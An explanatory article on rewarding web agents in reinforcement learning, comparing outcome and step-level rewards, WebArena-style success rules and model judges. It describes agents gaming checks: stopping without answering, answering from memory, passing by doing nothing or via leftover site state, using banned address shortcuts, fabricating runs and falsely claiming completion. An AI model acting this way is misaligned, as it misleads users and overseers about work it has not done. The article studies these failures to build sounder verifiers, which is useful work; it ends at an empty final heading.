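# Outcome-only and step-level rewards for training web agents, and success checks that pass without the task being done

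## What a web agent does and how it is rewarded

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a person's request, such as "cancel my last order" or "find the cheapest flight on Friday". The model opens pages, clicks links, fills in forms and, if needed, gives a written answer. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

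The score determines what the agent learns, and it is hard to get right. Suppose a user asks what an order cost, and the agent opens the right order page but stops without replying. The browser then shows much the same page as it would after a good attempt, so a rule that checks only that page marks the attempt a success, and training reinforces it. Developers also have to decide whether to score the attempt once, when it ends, or at individual steps.

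### The loop of observing and acting

A web agent repeatedly receives a description of the current page and picks an action, which the browser carries out. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes one such cycle for a family of models that operate both desktop programs and browsers. In the browser, the agent receives a screenshot and the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page.

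Much of the research on web agents uses one set of tasks, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Its 812 tasks take place on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration system, which researchers host on their own machines. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 test tasks that leaves out requests spanning several sites and corrects a few dozen faulty tasks.

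In WebArena, the agent observes the page's URL, the open tabs and the content of the active tab. That content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a trimmed version of the DOM that keeps the useful elements and lists their roles and text. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch tabs or go directly to a URL. To press an "Add to Cart" button that the tree lists as element 1582, the agent clicks element 1582.

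One further action, stop, ends the attempt and has a slot for an answer. In a worked example that Zhou and colleagues put in the agent's prompt, the user asks for the price of an HP fax machine, the page lists it at $279.49, and the agent stops with "$279.49" in the slot. The prompt tells the agent to fill the slot if the user wants a text answer and to write "N/A" if the task is impossible. The slot is how the agent gives text to the user, but an agent can easily stop without filling it.

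Some attempts end before the agent chooses to stop. Zhou and colleagues cut an agent off after 30 steps, or earlier if it kept repeating an action on the same page or issued three invalid actions in a row. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of pages and actions in one attempt. The final page state is what the browser shows when the run ends, along with the page's address.

### What the agent cannot see

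Most of a website's state never appears on the screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, lists the hidden parts as databases, files, application memory and the state of the network. The agent receives only an observation that this hidden state produces. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Because one observation is rarely enough, the agent has to base each action on the whole history of pages and actions so far.

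On a shopping site, a list of past orders may show dates and order numbers but not the amount paid, so an agent that needs the amount has to open the order's page and scroll down. An agent that changes a delivery address has a different problem, because the filled-in form looks finished before the change has been saved to the shop's database.

An agent's belief that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5. The reviewers traced eight of the failures to an incomplete form or edit, where the agent had left out a required input, save or confirmation. In seven of the 102 runs, the agent had recorded the task as 100% complete in its running notes.

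The scorer may have access to more information than the agent. On a self-hosted site, a scoring program can query the database to check whether a booking exists. On someone else's live site it usually cannot, and Hu and colleagues note that the reward must then be based on a proxy computed from observations. In that case, the scorer has roughly the same partial view as the agent.

### Three kinds of task

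Zhou and colleagues sort requests by the result the user wants. In an information-seeking task, the user wants a text answer to a question such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo". In a navigation task, the user wants to reach a page, such as the one showing a developer the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them. In a content or configuration task, the user wants to change something on the site, for instance by adding a forum post that asks whether one needs a car in New York.

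Each kind of task is complete at a different point, and WebArena's success checks follow this division. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) summarizes the checks as the right output, the right change to the site, or the right address displaying the right content. A navigation task is complete when the agent reaches the right page, while an information-seeking task is complete only when the agent gives the user the answer.

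The wording of a request doesn't always make clear what type of task it is. Zhou and colleagues classify "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating" as navigation, though many people would be satisfied with just the chair's name. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an audited release of the benchmark, requires the agent to declare whether it retrieved data, navigated or changed something. According to the *v1.0.0* notes, the reason is that an agent may mistake a request to open a page for a request to find a value, fail to find the value, and still pass because it happens to be on the right page.

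Web agents have become much better at these tasks. The best one that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of them. By July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gave scores of 73.6% for its own model and 71.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, after Qwen's developers had corrected some of the scoring scripts. *WebArena-Pro*, by Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), is a harder test with 300 tasks across 20 applications. Some of the tasks require listening to audio or watching video, and the best agents completed 62.3% of the full set.

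These percentages depend heavily on the set-up and the scoring as well as the model. The Qwen report gives GPT-5.5 a score of 69.5% on WebArena. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite with at most 25 actions per task. In their best setting, it scored 30.9% with the automatic scorer and 38.2% after human reviewers restored successes the scorer had missed. The two evaluations used different task sets, different software around the model and quite possibly different action limits, so the gap has no single cause.

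### Policies and rewards

A policy maps the history so far to the next action. A web agent's policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent did. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward over many runs. The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. It needs no reward, but it teaches the agent little about the situations its own mistakes lead to.

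An outcome reward is a single score for a whole run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is given when the run ends, and earlier steps receive no reward. NorthCUA uses outcome rewards in its reinforcement learning stage. Several copies of the agent attempt the same task from identical starting conditions, and a task-specific program checks what each one produced. The result of that check is the reward for the whole attempt. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another.

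Outcome-only rewards are appealing because nobody has to specify how to do the task, only how to recognise that it is done. The drawback is that each run provides little information. Hu and colleagues put typical runs for graphical-interface agents at 50 to 200 steps, and a 0 at the end of 200 steps could result from one bad click or a plan that never made sense. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

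A step-level reward, or process reward, scores a single action or stage within a run. A measure that Gan and colleagues devised for their audit, and did not use for training, gives the idea. They split each request into subgoals that a reviewer could verify and defined progress after step *t* as

*P*(*t*) = (subgoals verified after step *t*) ÷ (all subgoals in the task).

The change in progress from one step to the next, *P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1), is positive when an action achieves a subgoal and negative when it undoes one. A trainer could use that change as a reward at every step.

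The same audit suggests a risk in rewarding progress. Among the 40 failed runs that used up their action budget and that reviewers could analyse, the highest verified progress averaged 56.2%. An agent rewarded in proportion to progress would, on average, have held more than half the available reward at its peak in these runs, even though it completed none of the tasks. Whether that helps or distorts learning depends on how the step rewards relate to the final one.

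Both kinds of reward depend on something measurable. The success check is the rule or model that decides whether a run counts as a success. It is a proxy for whether the user's request was met, so it can pass a failed run (a false positive) or fail a successful one (a false negative). Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task, and it does not require cunning. For example, if an agent earns 1 for stopping on the right page whether or not it replies, the reward does not discourage it from dropping the reply. Rewards computed from page addresses, form contents and the like are easier to audit than people's general preferences, but Hu and colleagues explicitly do not assume that these rewards are complete or impossible to game.

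### Four runs at one task

In an invented task that illustrates these distinctions, a user of an online shop asks, "How much did I pay for my most recent order?" The correct answer is $41.90. The request resembles real ones. WebArena's shopping account has more than 35 orders, and one task in WebArena-Lite is to find the number of the most recent order still under delivery. Four runs, A to D, end as follows.

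| Run | What the agent does | Actions | Page at the end | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the account, the order history and the latest order, scrolls to the total, answers | 5 | Latest order | $41.90 |
| B | Makes the same three clicks, then stops | 4 | Latest order | "Done" |
| C | Opens the latest order as in A, reads the page, answers | 5 | Latest order | $14.90 |
| D | Answers at once, without opening the order | 1 | Starting page | $41.90 |

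In run A the user gets the right amount, and the agent has seen the figure it reports.

In run B the user gets no amount. Someone watching the browser could scroll down and read the total, but a person who delegates the task to an agent is probably not watching. ServiceNow uses this pattern to explain why it rebuilt WebArena's checks. On a task that asks for data, an agent reaches the correct page without retrieving the data, and the run still passes because the original check covered only the page.

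In run C, the user promptly gets an answer in the right form, but with two digits swapped. This may well be worse for the user than run B, because "Done" obviously doesn't answer the question, while $14.90 looks like a good answer. Selecting a wrong value or item was the main cause of six of the 102 failures that Gan and colleagues classified. Premature answers, given before the agent had the evidence or confirmation the task required, accounted for 13.

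In run D, the agent gives the user the correct amount without having looked it up. It could have guessed, but a guess is unlikely to be exact to the cent, so it more likely memorised the amount. Researchers can reset WebArena's sites to a fixed starting state. In training with such resets, the latest order would cost $41.90 in every attempt, and an agent that practises the task for long enough could learn the amount instead of how to find it. That agent would give a real customer the wrong amount after their next purchase.

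The designer of the reward has to decide whether D counts as a success, because existing practice differs. *VisualAgentBench* judges only whether the agent completed the task, not how, so it would pass D. Kerboua and colleagues attach criteria to each task, some about the result and some about actions, such as having viewed a particular chat history, and the run must meet all of them. If one criterion were that the agent open the latest order, D would fail.

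Gan and colleagues lean the same way. Their reviewers would not change a failure to a success when no evidence from a page supported the answer. But they reviewed only runs that the automatic scorer had rejected, so a correct guess that the scorer accepted would have stayed among the successes. Their count of three unsupported guesses therefore can't show how common runs like D are. Passing D is defensible in a one-off test of whether the user got the right amount, but the case for failing it is stronger in training, because passing it would reward the agent for answering without looking.

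## Writing a rule that checks success

Anyone who compares runs A and B can tell that A should pass and B should fail. In training, a program has to reach the same verdicts over thousands of runs, using only the evidence its author programmed it to collect. WebArena is useful for studying how such programs fail because its rules are public and several groups have rechecked its verdicts by hand.

Zhou and colleagues define the reward as a function of every action in the run and every state the site passed through, but each of their actual rules uses only a small part of that record.

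### What each rule inspects

An answer rule compares the text in the agent's answer slot with a human-written reference answer. WebArena has three versions of this rule. Exact match requires identical text and suits questions with one standard answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. Must-include requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer. For a request for a customer's name and email address, for example, it checks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" and ignores the rest. Fuzzy match uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, since people can write a walking time of "2h58min" in many ways.

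All three versions use only the text. They don't check which pages the agent opened or what it may have changed on the site.

An address rule compares the browser's address at the end of the run with the expected one. For the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the agent passes if the browser ends on the list of merge requests filtered to that user. The rule ignores the agent's answer and how the run ended. ServiceNow points out that an agent can pass by running out of steps while it happens to be on the right page.

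A program rule uses a locator to fetch content by querying the database, calling the site's API or selecting a page element. It then tests that content, often for keywords. For a request to post a question about needing a car in New York, the locator finds the newest post, and the program requires "/f/nyc" in its address and "a car in NYC" in its text. A post in /f/nyc that reads "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would also pass, even though it doesn't ask the question.

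Rules written as programs can check records that never appear on the screen, but they check only what their writers thought of. One WebArena task is to delete a scammer's reviews. A program that confirmed only that those reviews were gone would also pass an agent that had deleted every review on the site. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests web agents in five languages, also checks that nothing else changed when a task implies that nothing else should.

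*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse gap in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. The program for one forum task checked that three forums were absent from the user's sidebar but never checked for the subscription the user had asked for, so an agent that did nothing scored 1.

### The rules applied to the four runs

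For the question about the most recent order, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer includes "41.90" | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| The final address is the latest order's page | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| A program finds "41.90" on the final page | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| A program finds a $41.90 order in the shop's database | pass | pass | pass | pass |
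| The answer includes "41.90" and the final address is the latest order's page | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The address rule passes run B, where the user gets no amount, and run C, where the user gets a wrong one. Searching the final page for the right figure doesn't help, because the shop displays the figure whether or not the agent reads it. The database program is useless for this task because the request changes nothing in the shop. The order exists before the agent starts, so any run would pass.

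The must-include rule handles B and C correctly and passes D. Exact match would give the same verdicts, and so would fuzzy match if the model noticed the swapped digits in run C. But must-include has a weakness that does not show up in any of the four runs. An agent could list the totals of all the orders in the account, more than 35 of them, and pass because $41.90 is somewhere in the list. The user would still not know which order was the latest. An answer of "$141.90" would also pass, since it contains "41.90". Monjur and colleagues accept an answer only if it contains an expected value and none of the alternatives they have excluded. Here the designer would exclude the other totals.

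Requiring both the answer and the address passes only run A, which is the right result if the designer wants D to fail. An agent can still pass by listing every total while the latest order is open. The rule also fails an agent that opens the order, notes the amount, returns to the shop's front page and then replies, because the final address is wrong even though the agent did everything the user wanted. Checking whether the agent visited the order's page at any point in the run avoids this second problem.

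Addresses are also awkward to compare because one page can have several, for instance with different sort orders at the end. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* lets a designer match an address exactly, by its beginning or by a pattern, and list parameters to ignore.

### How an information task ends up with the wrong rule

A mismatch between a request and its rule usually begins when someone decides what kind of task the request is, since that determines the kind of rule it gets. An author who would never check "How much did I pay?" by looking only at an address might still read "Show me what I paid for my last order" as navigation, as Zhou and colleagues read the request for the best-rated chair. The request would then get an address rule, and run B would pass.

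Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates with blanks and filled them in to produce the 812 tasks, about three per template. A wrong decision about a template would normally affect every task made from it.

Convenience also favors checking the page address. A rule that checks the answer needs a correct answer on file, and Zhou and colleagues had two people work out each one, with a third to settle disagreements. For a rule that checks the address, the author can do the task once and copy the address from the browser. On a live site, a product page's address may also stay the same for months while the price changes, so the address rule stays valid longer. But it checks only whether the agent reached the page, not whether it found the correct price.

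WebArena-Verified catches runs like B by checking the operation that the agent has to declare. Under the rules in ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent fails a retrieval task if it reports only navigating, even if it stopped on the right page.

The declaration helps only if the task's author chose the right type. If the author had labeled the order question as navigation, an agent that correctly reported retrieving $41.90 would fail for declaring the wrong operation. Someone still has to read each request and decide what the user wants, and ServiceNow's reviewers checked every task by hand.

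### Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected

Rules of the right type also make mistakes. Daniel Kang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that an agent passed a WebArena task about the duration of a route by answering "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53 minutes, when the correct answer was 63. Kang attributes the verdict to the language model that compares answers. Zhou and colleagues had measured nearly perfect performance for their model on such comparisons. Both findings can be true because a model can score well on average over ordinary answers and still fail on odd ones.

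Kang estimates that string matching and the model comparison together misstate WebArena scores by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. He also reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that includes airline customer service. The benchmark's rules look for substrings and compare the final database with the expected one. Doing nothing can pass the database comparison only when the database is supposed to stay unchanged, so those tasks need further evidence that the agent understood the request. In 2026, researchers showed that agents could pass several benchmarks without solving the tasks.

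Rules also fail some successful runs. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) warned that rule-based methods are hard to extend to new tasks and may not recognise a successful run. Gan and colleagues have since measured the second problem on WebArena-Lite. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. Reviewers then examined every run that the automatic scorer had failed.

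| Setting | Passed by the scorer | After human review | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The scorer missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the runs that reviewers counted as successful, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Some of these runs gave a correct answer in a format the rule didn't accept. Others made the right change to the site but failed a final string rule, or finished the work and then stopped in a way the scorer couldn't handle.

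The reviewers accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text and a different order when the user hadn't specified one. They did not accept half-completed forms or the agent's own claim to have finished. In one run that they still counted as a failure, the agent had entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report.

These errors distort comparisons as well as totals. At 15 actions, the scorer passed 49 runs with guidance and 49 without, so the guidance appeared to do nothing. After human review, the guided agent led by three. At 25 actions, review cut its lead from eight to six. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and neither corrected difference is statistically significant, so we can't tell from the table whether the guidance works. But the results do show that a faulty rule may penalise one agent more than another, so it's risky to assume the errors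 will cancel out.

The reviewers looked only at runs the scorer had marked as failures, so their corrections could only raise the score. If the scorer also passed runs like B, those runs still count as successes in the corrected figures, and the audit doesn't measure how common such false positives are.

### Repairing the rules: WebArena-Verified

ServiceNow audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the rules that had caused trouble. Instead of free text, the agent now returns a structured record with the type of operation, a status, the data it retrieved and details of any error. For the order question, a correct record would give the type as retrieval, the status as success and the data as 41.90.

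The status field in WebArena-Verified replaces "N/A", which was the correct answer to every impossible task in WebArena, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. An agent could therefore pass these tasks by giving up easily. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, its success on the impossible tasks rose from 44.44% to 77.78%, but it also wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. WebArena-Verified has separate codes for cases such as an item that doesn't exist or an action the user has no permission to take, so an agent that gives up can fail by reporting the wrong reason.

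Typed comparison replaces substring search. The scorer converts the agent's data and the reference to a common form for their type, such as a date, an amount of money or a set of coordinates, and then compares them. In ServiceNow's worked example, an agent reports monthly order counts under "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the scorer converts these to full month names before checking them. Typed comparison rejects 141.90 when the reference is 41.90, and it rejects a list of 35 totals when the reference is a single total.

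A rule that checks an answer works only if the agent knows what form the answer should take. One original task asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted the phrase differently. ServiceNow now tells the agent to return a name, a state and a postal code for each airport. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, specifying answer formats like this and rewording requests to have checkable answers let the company stop using a language model for scoring entirely.

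For navigation and for changes to a site, the new rules check a log of the traffic between the browser and the site. The log records each request's address, its method and whether the server accepted it. A designer can score the same log again later without running the site. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the log is also more stable than a page's layout, which changes with each redesign. Kang describes a rule in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, that failed agents that had acted correctly because it looked for a page element the website's owners had since removed. He estimates that outdated websites led OSWorld to understate agents' performance by 28 percentage points.

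ServiceNow reports about 11% fewer false negatives (runs wrongly marked as failed) for the one baseline agent it evaluated. Gan and colleagues measured success rate in percentage points, so the two results can't be compared directly. An agent that already follows format instructions closely would probably gain less from the repair.

Some problems remain even after an audit of this size. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, still excluded tasks that were vaguely worded or that nobody could evaluate, which left 581 across four sites. The excluded tasks included drafting a message without submitting it, which leaves nothing on the site for an outcome check to find. Their agent used programming interfaces as well as the browser, and a rule based on browser traffic would fail it for completing a task through those interfaces, so they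 had to adapt the scoring to judge outcomes instead.

Run D shows another gap. Every task in WebArena-Verified has a rule for the agent's answer, but ServiceNow notes that retrieval tasks may not need a rule for network traffic. On a task without a traffic rule, an agent passes if it declares a retrieval and reports 41.90 from memory.

### Requiring evidence from the site

WebRetriever, a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, addresses run D. In its end-to-end track, an agent succeeds only if its answer is correct and it reaches the page that holds the evidence. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a 2026 competition on that track, and uses the author's own logs to explain why a correct answer isn't enough. When an early version of the agent met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, it answered from memory. On another task, the model wrote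 out an entire imaginary run in one reply, including the website's responses, and submitted an answer at step 1. To prevent such invented runs, Han kept only the first action in each reply.

Shortcuts were far more common than inventions. Han's early agent could type in any web address, and it did so 692 times across 70 practice tasks. It visited search engines on 21 of the tasks and queried data services directly on 18. These shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers. A rule that checked only the answer would have passed all of those runs, although the competition required the agent to work through the designated site. Han removed the agent's ability to type in addresses.

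In VisualWebArena, Wei and colleagues found a case very close to run D. One task asked the agent to look up a fact on Wikipedia that the model could recall by itself. This task accounted for 9 of the 11 successes on tasks that combined the forum with another site, and the agent didn't open Wikipedia in any of the nine. They left the task out of their main results.

The evidence requirement is also useful when the reference answer is wrong. Of the 100 public tasks Han practised on, 13 had a reference that was out of date or used a different definition, such as the warming effect of a gas over 100 years instead of 20. An agent that read the site correctly would fail an answer rule on these tasks, and only the run and its final page could show it was right. Han recommends storing a dated screenshot of the evidence with every reference answer.

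In the competition, the organisers reviewed runs and code by hand, which isn't practical for every run in training. An automatic version would search the run's log for a visit to the latest order's page before the answer. This check would fail run D as described, but an agent could still pass by opening the page, ignoring it and answering from memory. Someone who controls the shop could also change the order's total each time the site resets and update the reference to match, so that a memorised $41.90 would fail even without the log check.

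### State left over from earlier runs

A program that inspects the site after a run also finds changes made by earlier agents. Suppose one agent subscribes the user to a forum and nobody resets the site. The next agent given the same task can stop immediately and still pass, because the program will find the subscription.

Resetting the site between runs prevents this, but someone has to run the reset scripts. Each task also had a field that marked whether it needed a reset, which ServiceNow deleted after finding it set to false on every task. Wei and colleagues found that the corresponding setting did nothing on VisualWebArena's forum, so subscriptions accumulated across runs. They audited 37 successes on nine tasks whose rules read the list of subscriptions. In six of those successes, the agent had never visited the forum it was supposed to join.

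That is about 16% of the successes. Three of the six came from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, working from a text version of each page, and they were its only successes on those tasks in that setting. When Wei and colleagues rescored all six successes as failures, one of their six comparisons between ways of showing the page to the agent no longer held up.

The same audit found no such cases among another 37 successes on WebArena, but it counted a success as earned if the agent had visited the forum at all. In at least one run, the agent arrived at a forum that an earlier run had joined, read the word "Unsubscribe" on the button and finished without doing anything. Gan and colleagues reset the sites before their evaluations but still flagged at least one task where the preceding run may have affected the result.

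Leftover state can also make a correct run fail the check. If an earlier agent bought something in the shop, the most recent order is no longer the one for $41.90. An agent that does exactly what A did will correctly report the new amount, and the answer rule will mark the run as a failure.

It is safest to give every run its own freshly restored copy of the site and to apply the success check once before the agent acts. If the check already passes, passing it again later won't show whether the agent did anything. For tasks that change the site, the rule can also require the change to appear in the current run's traffic log, so that a subscription made by an earlier agent doesn't count.

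## Using a model to judge success

A rule-based success check needs either a stored correct answer or access to the site's data. Developers who train agents on other people's websites usually have neither. Many instead use a judge, a language or vision model that reads part of the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. A judge can accept an answer in any wording and doesn't need a separate program for each task. But it can pass an agent that found the right page and told the user nothing. This risk depends partly on which parts of the record the judge receives.

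### Why live websites call for judges

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote 643 tasks for 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. They could list every acceptable answer for only 22.3% of the tasks. The other tasks were open-ended (writing a summary, for example), had too many correct answers to list, or depended on changing information, such as flight prices.

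*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) later audited the same tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many already past. Location matters too, since ESPN's home page shows or hides some sports depending on the visitor's country. Storing a correct route through the site doesn't solve the problem. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark of recorded demonstrations, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated route.

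Model judges are also attractive on self-hosted sites, because rules reject many successful runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 runs, by four models on five benchmarks, with the results of each benchmark's own rules. The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts labelled successful. For example, an agent correctly named Acadia as the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, but failed the exact-match rule because it answered in a full sentence.

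In the same comparison, the experts judged 21% of the WebArena runs that the rules had passed to be failures. Gan and colleagues' audit did not establish how often rules pass failed runs.

### What each judge receives

In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on tasks that a model had invented, so nobody had written answers or rules for them. Their judge received the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer, and returned 0 or 1. They reasoned that confirming a product is in a shopping cart is much easier than finding it and putting it there. They also had a model write a checking program for each task, but the programs often required a page address that didn't exist, which made most tasks impossible to pass. Human reviewers disagreed with the final judge on 8.6% of runs.

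WebVoyager's judge receives the request, the agent's answer and the last *k* screenshots, but not the list of actions. He et al. reported 85.3% agreement between this judge, running on GPT-4V, and human reviewers. Other researchers have since chosen different values of *k*, such as 15 in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026).

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, which works in three steps. A model first lists the key points in the request, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, it uses the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

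The selection of screenshots matters most on long runs. OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents Xue and colleagues tested, often took more than 100 screenshots. As Operator's runs got longer, WebVoyager's judge and a judge that received only the final screenshot agreed with people less and less. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. When both judges used o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs across several agents, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

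WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because some agents don't return one, and because Xue and colleagues found that answers often contained invented claims that misled the judge. They blame those claims for many of the failed runs that WebVoyager's judge passed. Leaving out the answer does little harm when the task is to apply the right filters and display the results, which is the kind of task WebJudge's instructions concentrate on, but it is a serious problem when the user has asked a question.

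The four example runs show the difference. The table compares the three judges with the Universal Verifier, a newer system from Microsoft Research.

| Judge | Screenshots | List of actions | Final answer | Can it fail run B? | Can it fail run C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAE | The last three | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WebVoyager | All, or the last *k* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those it rates relevant | Yes | No | Only from the missing scroll | No |
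| Universal Verifier | The most relevant for each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PAE's judge has enough evidence to fail both runs. In run B, it receives the answer "Done", which contains no amount. In run C, it receives the answer $14.90 and a screenshot that shows $41.90. But run C is only five actions long. If the agent had opened three more pages before answering, the last three screenshots would not have shown the total, and the judge could not have checked the answer.

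A judge given the last screenshots without the answer would do worse. The screenshots from the end of runs A, B and C would show the latest order's page, so the judge could make the same mistake as a rule that checks the address.

WebJudge has this difficulty with run C, where the agent took the same route as in run A. Without the answer, the two records are identical, so no judge could tell them apart. Run B differs slightly because the agent never scrolled down to the total. A careful judge might notice that the amount never appeared, but if the shop printed the total at the top of the page, run B would also look the same as run A.

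A judge with enough evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the user asked for the minimum driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent got the time on screen but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge, running on GPT-4o, noted that the travel time was visible and passed the run. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

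### A rubric written before the run

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, designed the Universal Verifier to catch mistakes of this kind. First, a model that sees only the user's request writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. In early versions, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the criteria tended to match whatever the agent had done.

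Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the system's improvement to better rubrics. A common fault was phantom criteria, requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket information and links to the event and songs, so a good run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the phantom criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

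Criteria also have to be independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. Another user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that choice, but not for the look-up that followed, which was correct. Some criteria apply only under a condition. If the user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no direct flight exists, the system drops the criterion for that price from the total.

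After the run, a model scores every screenshot against every criterion, and the system keeps the few most relevant to each. This preserves evidence from an early page even if the agent moves on, which solves the problem of the longer run C. The method takes many model calls, with 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

The system then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may mean that the agent made an unfounded claim. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the system goes by the screenshots. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page it had opened showed 2.8%. This is the same failure as in run C, and Rosset and colleagues say that even people are likely to miss it.

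Run D also fails under this system, whose guidelines treat a price that appears in no screenshot as fabricated, even if the price is correct.

Last, the judge model checks for side effects, which a rubric can't list in advance. One user asked an agent to compare the shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent also put the part in the cart. Rosset and colleagues assume users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for additions like this.

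### Keeping the process score apart from the outcome score

The Universal Verifier returns two scores because an agent can do everything right and still leave the user with nothing. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task. If *A* is the set of criteria that apply, it is

*r*<sub>proc</sub> = (sum of points earned over *A*) ÷ (sum of points available over *A*),

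which gives a number between 0 and 1. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise.

The agent loses process points only for failures it could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, making an arithmetic error, claiming success without evidence or giving up after one attempt. It isn't penalized for problems outside its control, such as a login wall without credentials, a CAPTCHA, a closed business or an out-of-stock product.

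An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets an outcome score of 0, though it can get full process credit if it reports the obstacle clearly. If it instead delivers a correct result from another source, it succeeds on both measures. An unrequested side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it only lowers the process score, by an amount that depends on how serious it is.

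The two scores are meant to disagree only when something outside the agent's control blocks the agent, but in practice the disagreement also depends on how the rubric distributes its points. Suppose a rubric for the order question gives 4 points for opening the latest order and 6 for reporting the amount. Run B then scores 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If the rubric instead gives 8 points for opening the order and 2 for reporting the amount, run B scores 0.8.

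Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a training pipeline that uses the same threshold to pick runs on live sites, alongside separate checks on efficiency and on whether the agent asked permission when it should have. With the second rubric, run B would pass the process threshold even though the user never learned the price. It would fail on the outcome score, so it is safer to require both scores to pass.

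Rosset and colleagues scored about 600 runs by GPT-5 on WebTailBench, another set of web tasks. Of these runs, 63.5% succeeded by process score and 39.9% by outcome score. They don't report how much of the gap comes from blocked agents and how much from agents that earned most of the points but missed what the user wanted.

Their diagnostic report has a code for run B's failure, "incomplete delivery", which applies when the agent had all the information it needed but didn't deliver the final output. In one example, a user asked for a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn, and the agent reached the right page and extracted the names but never returned them. One of the human reviewers at first gave the run too much credit, and later wrote about learning to separate "found the info" from "delivered the info".

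### How often the judges are wrong

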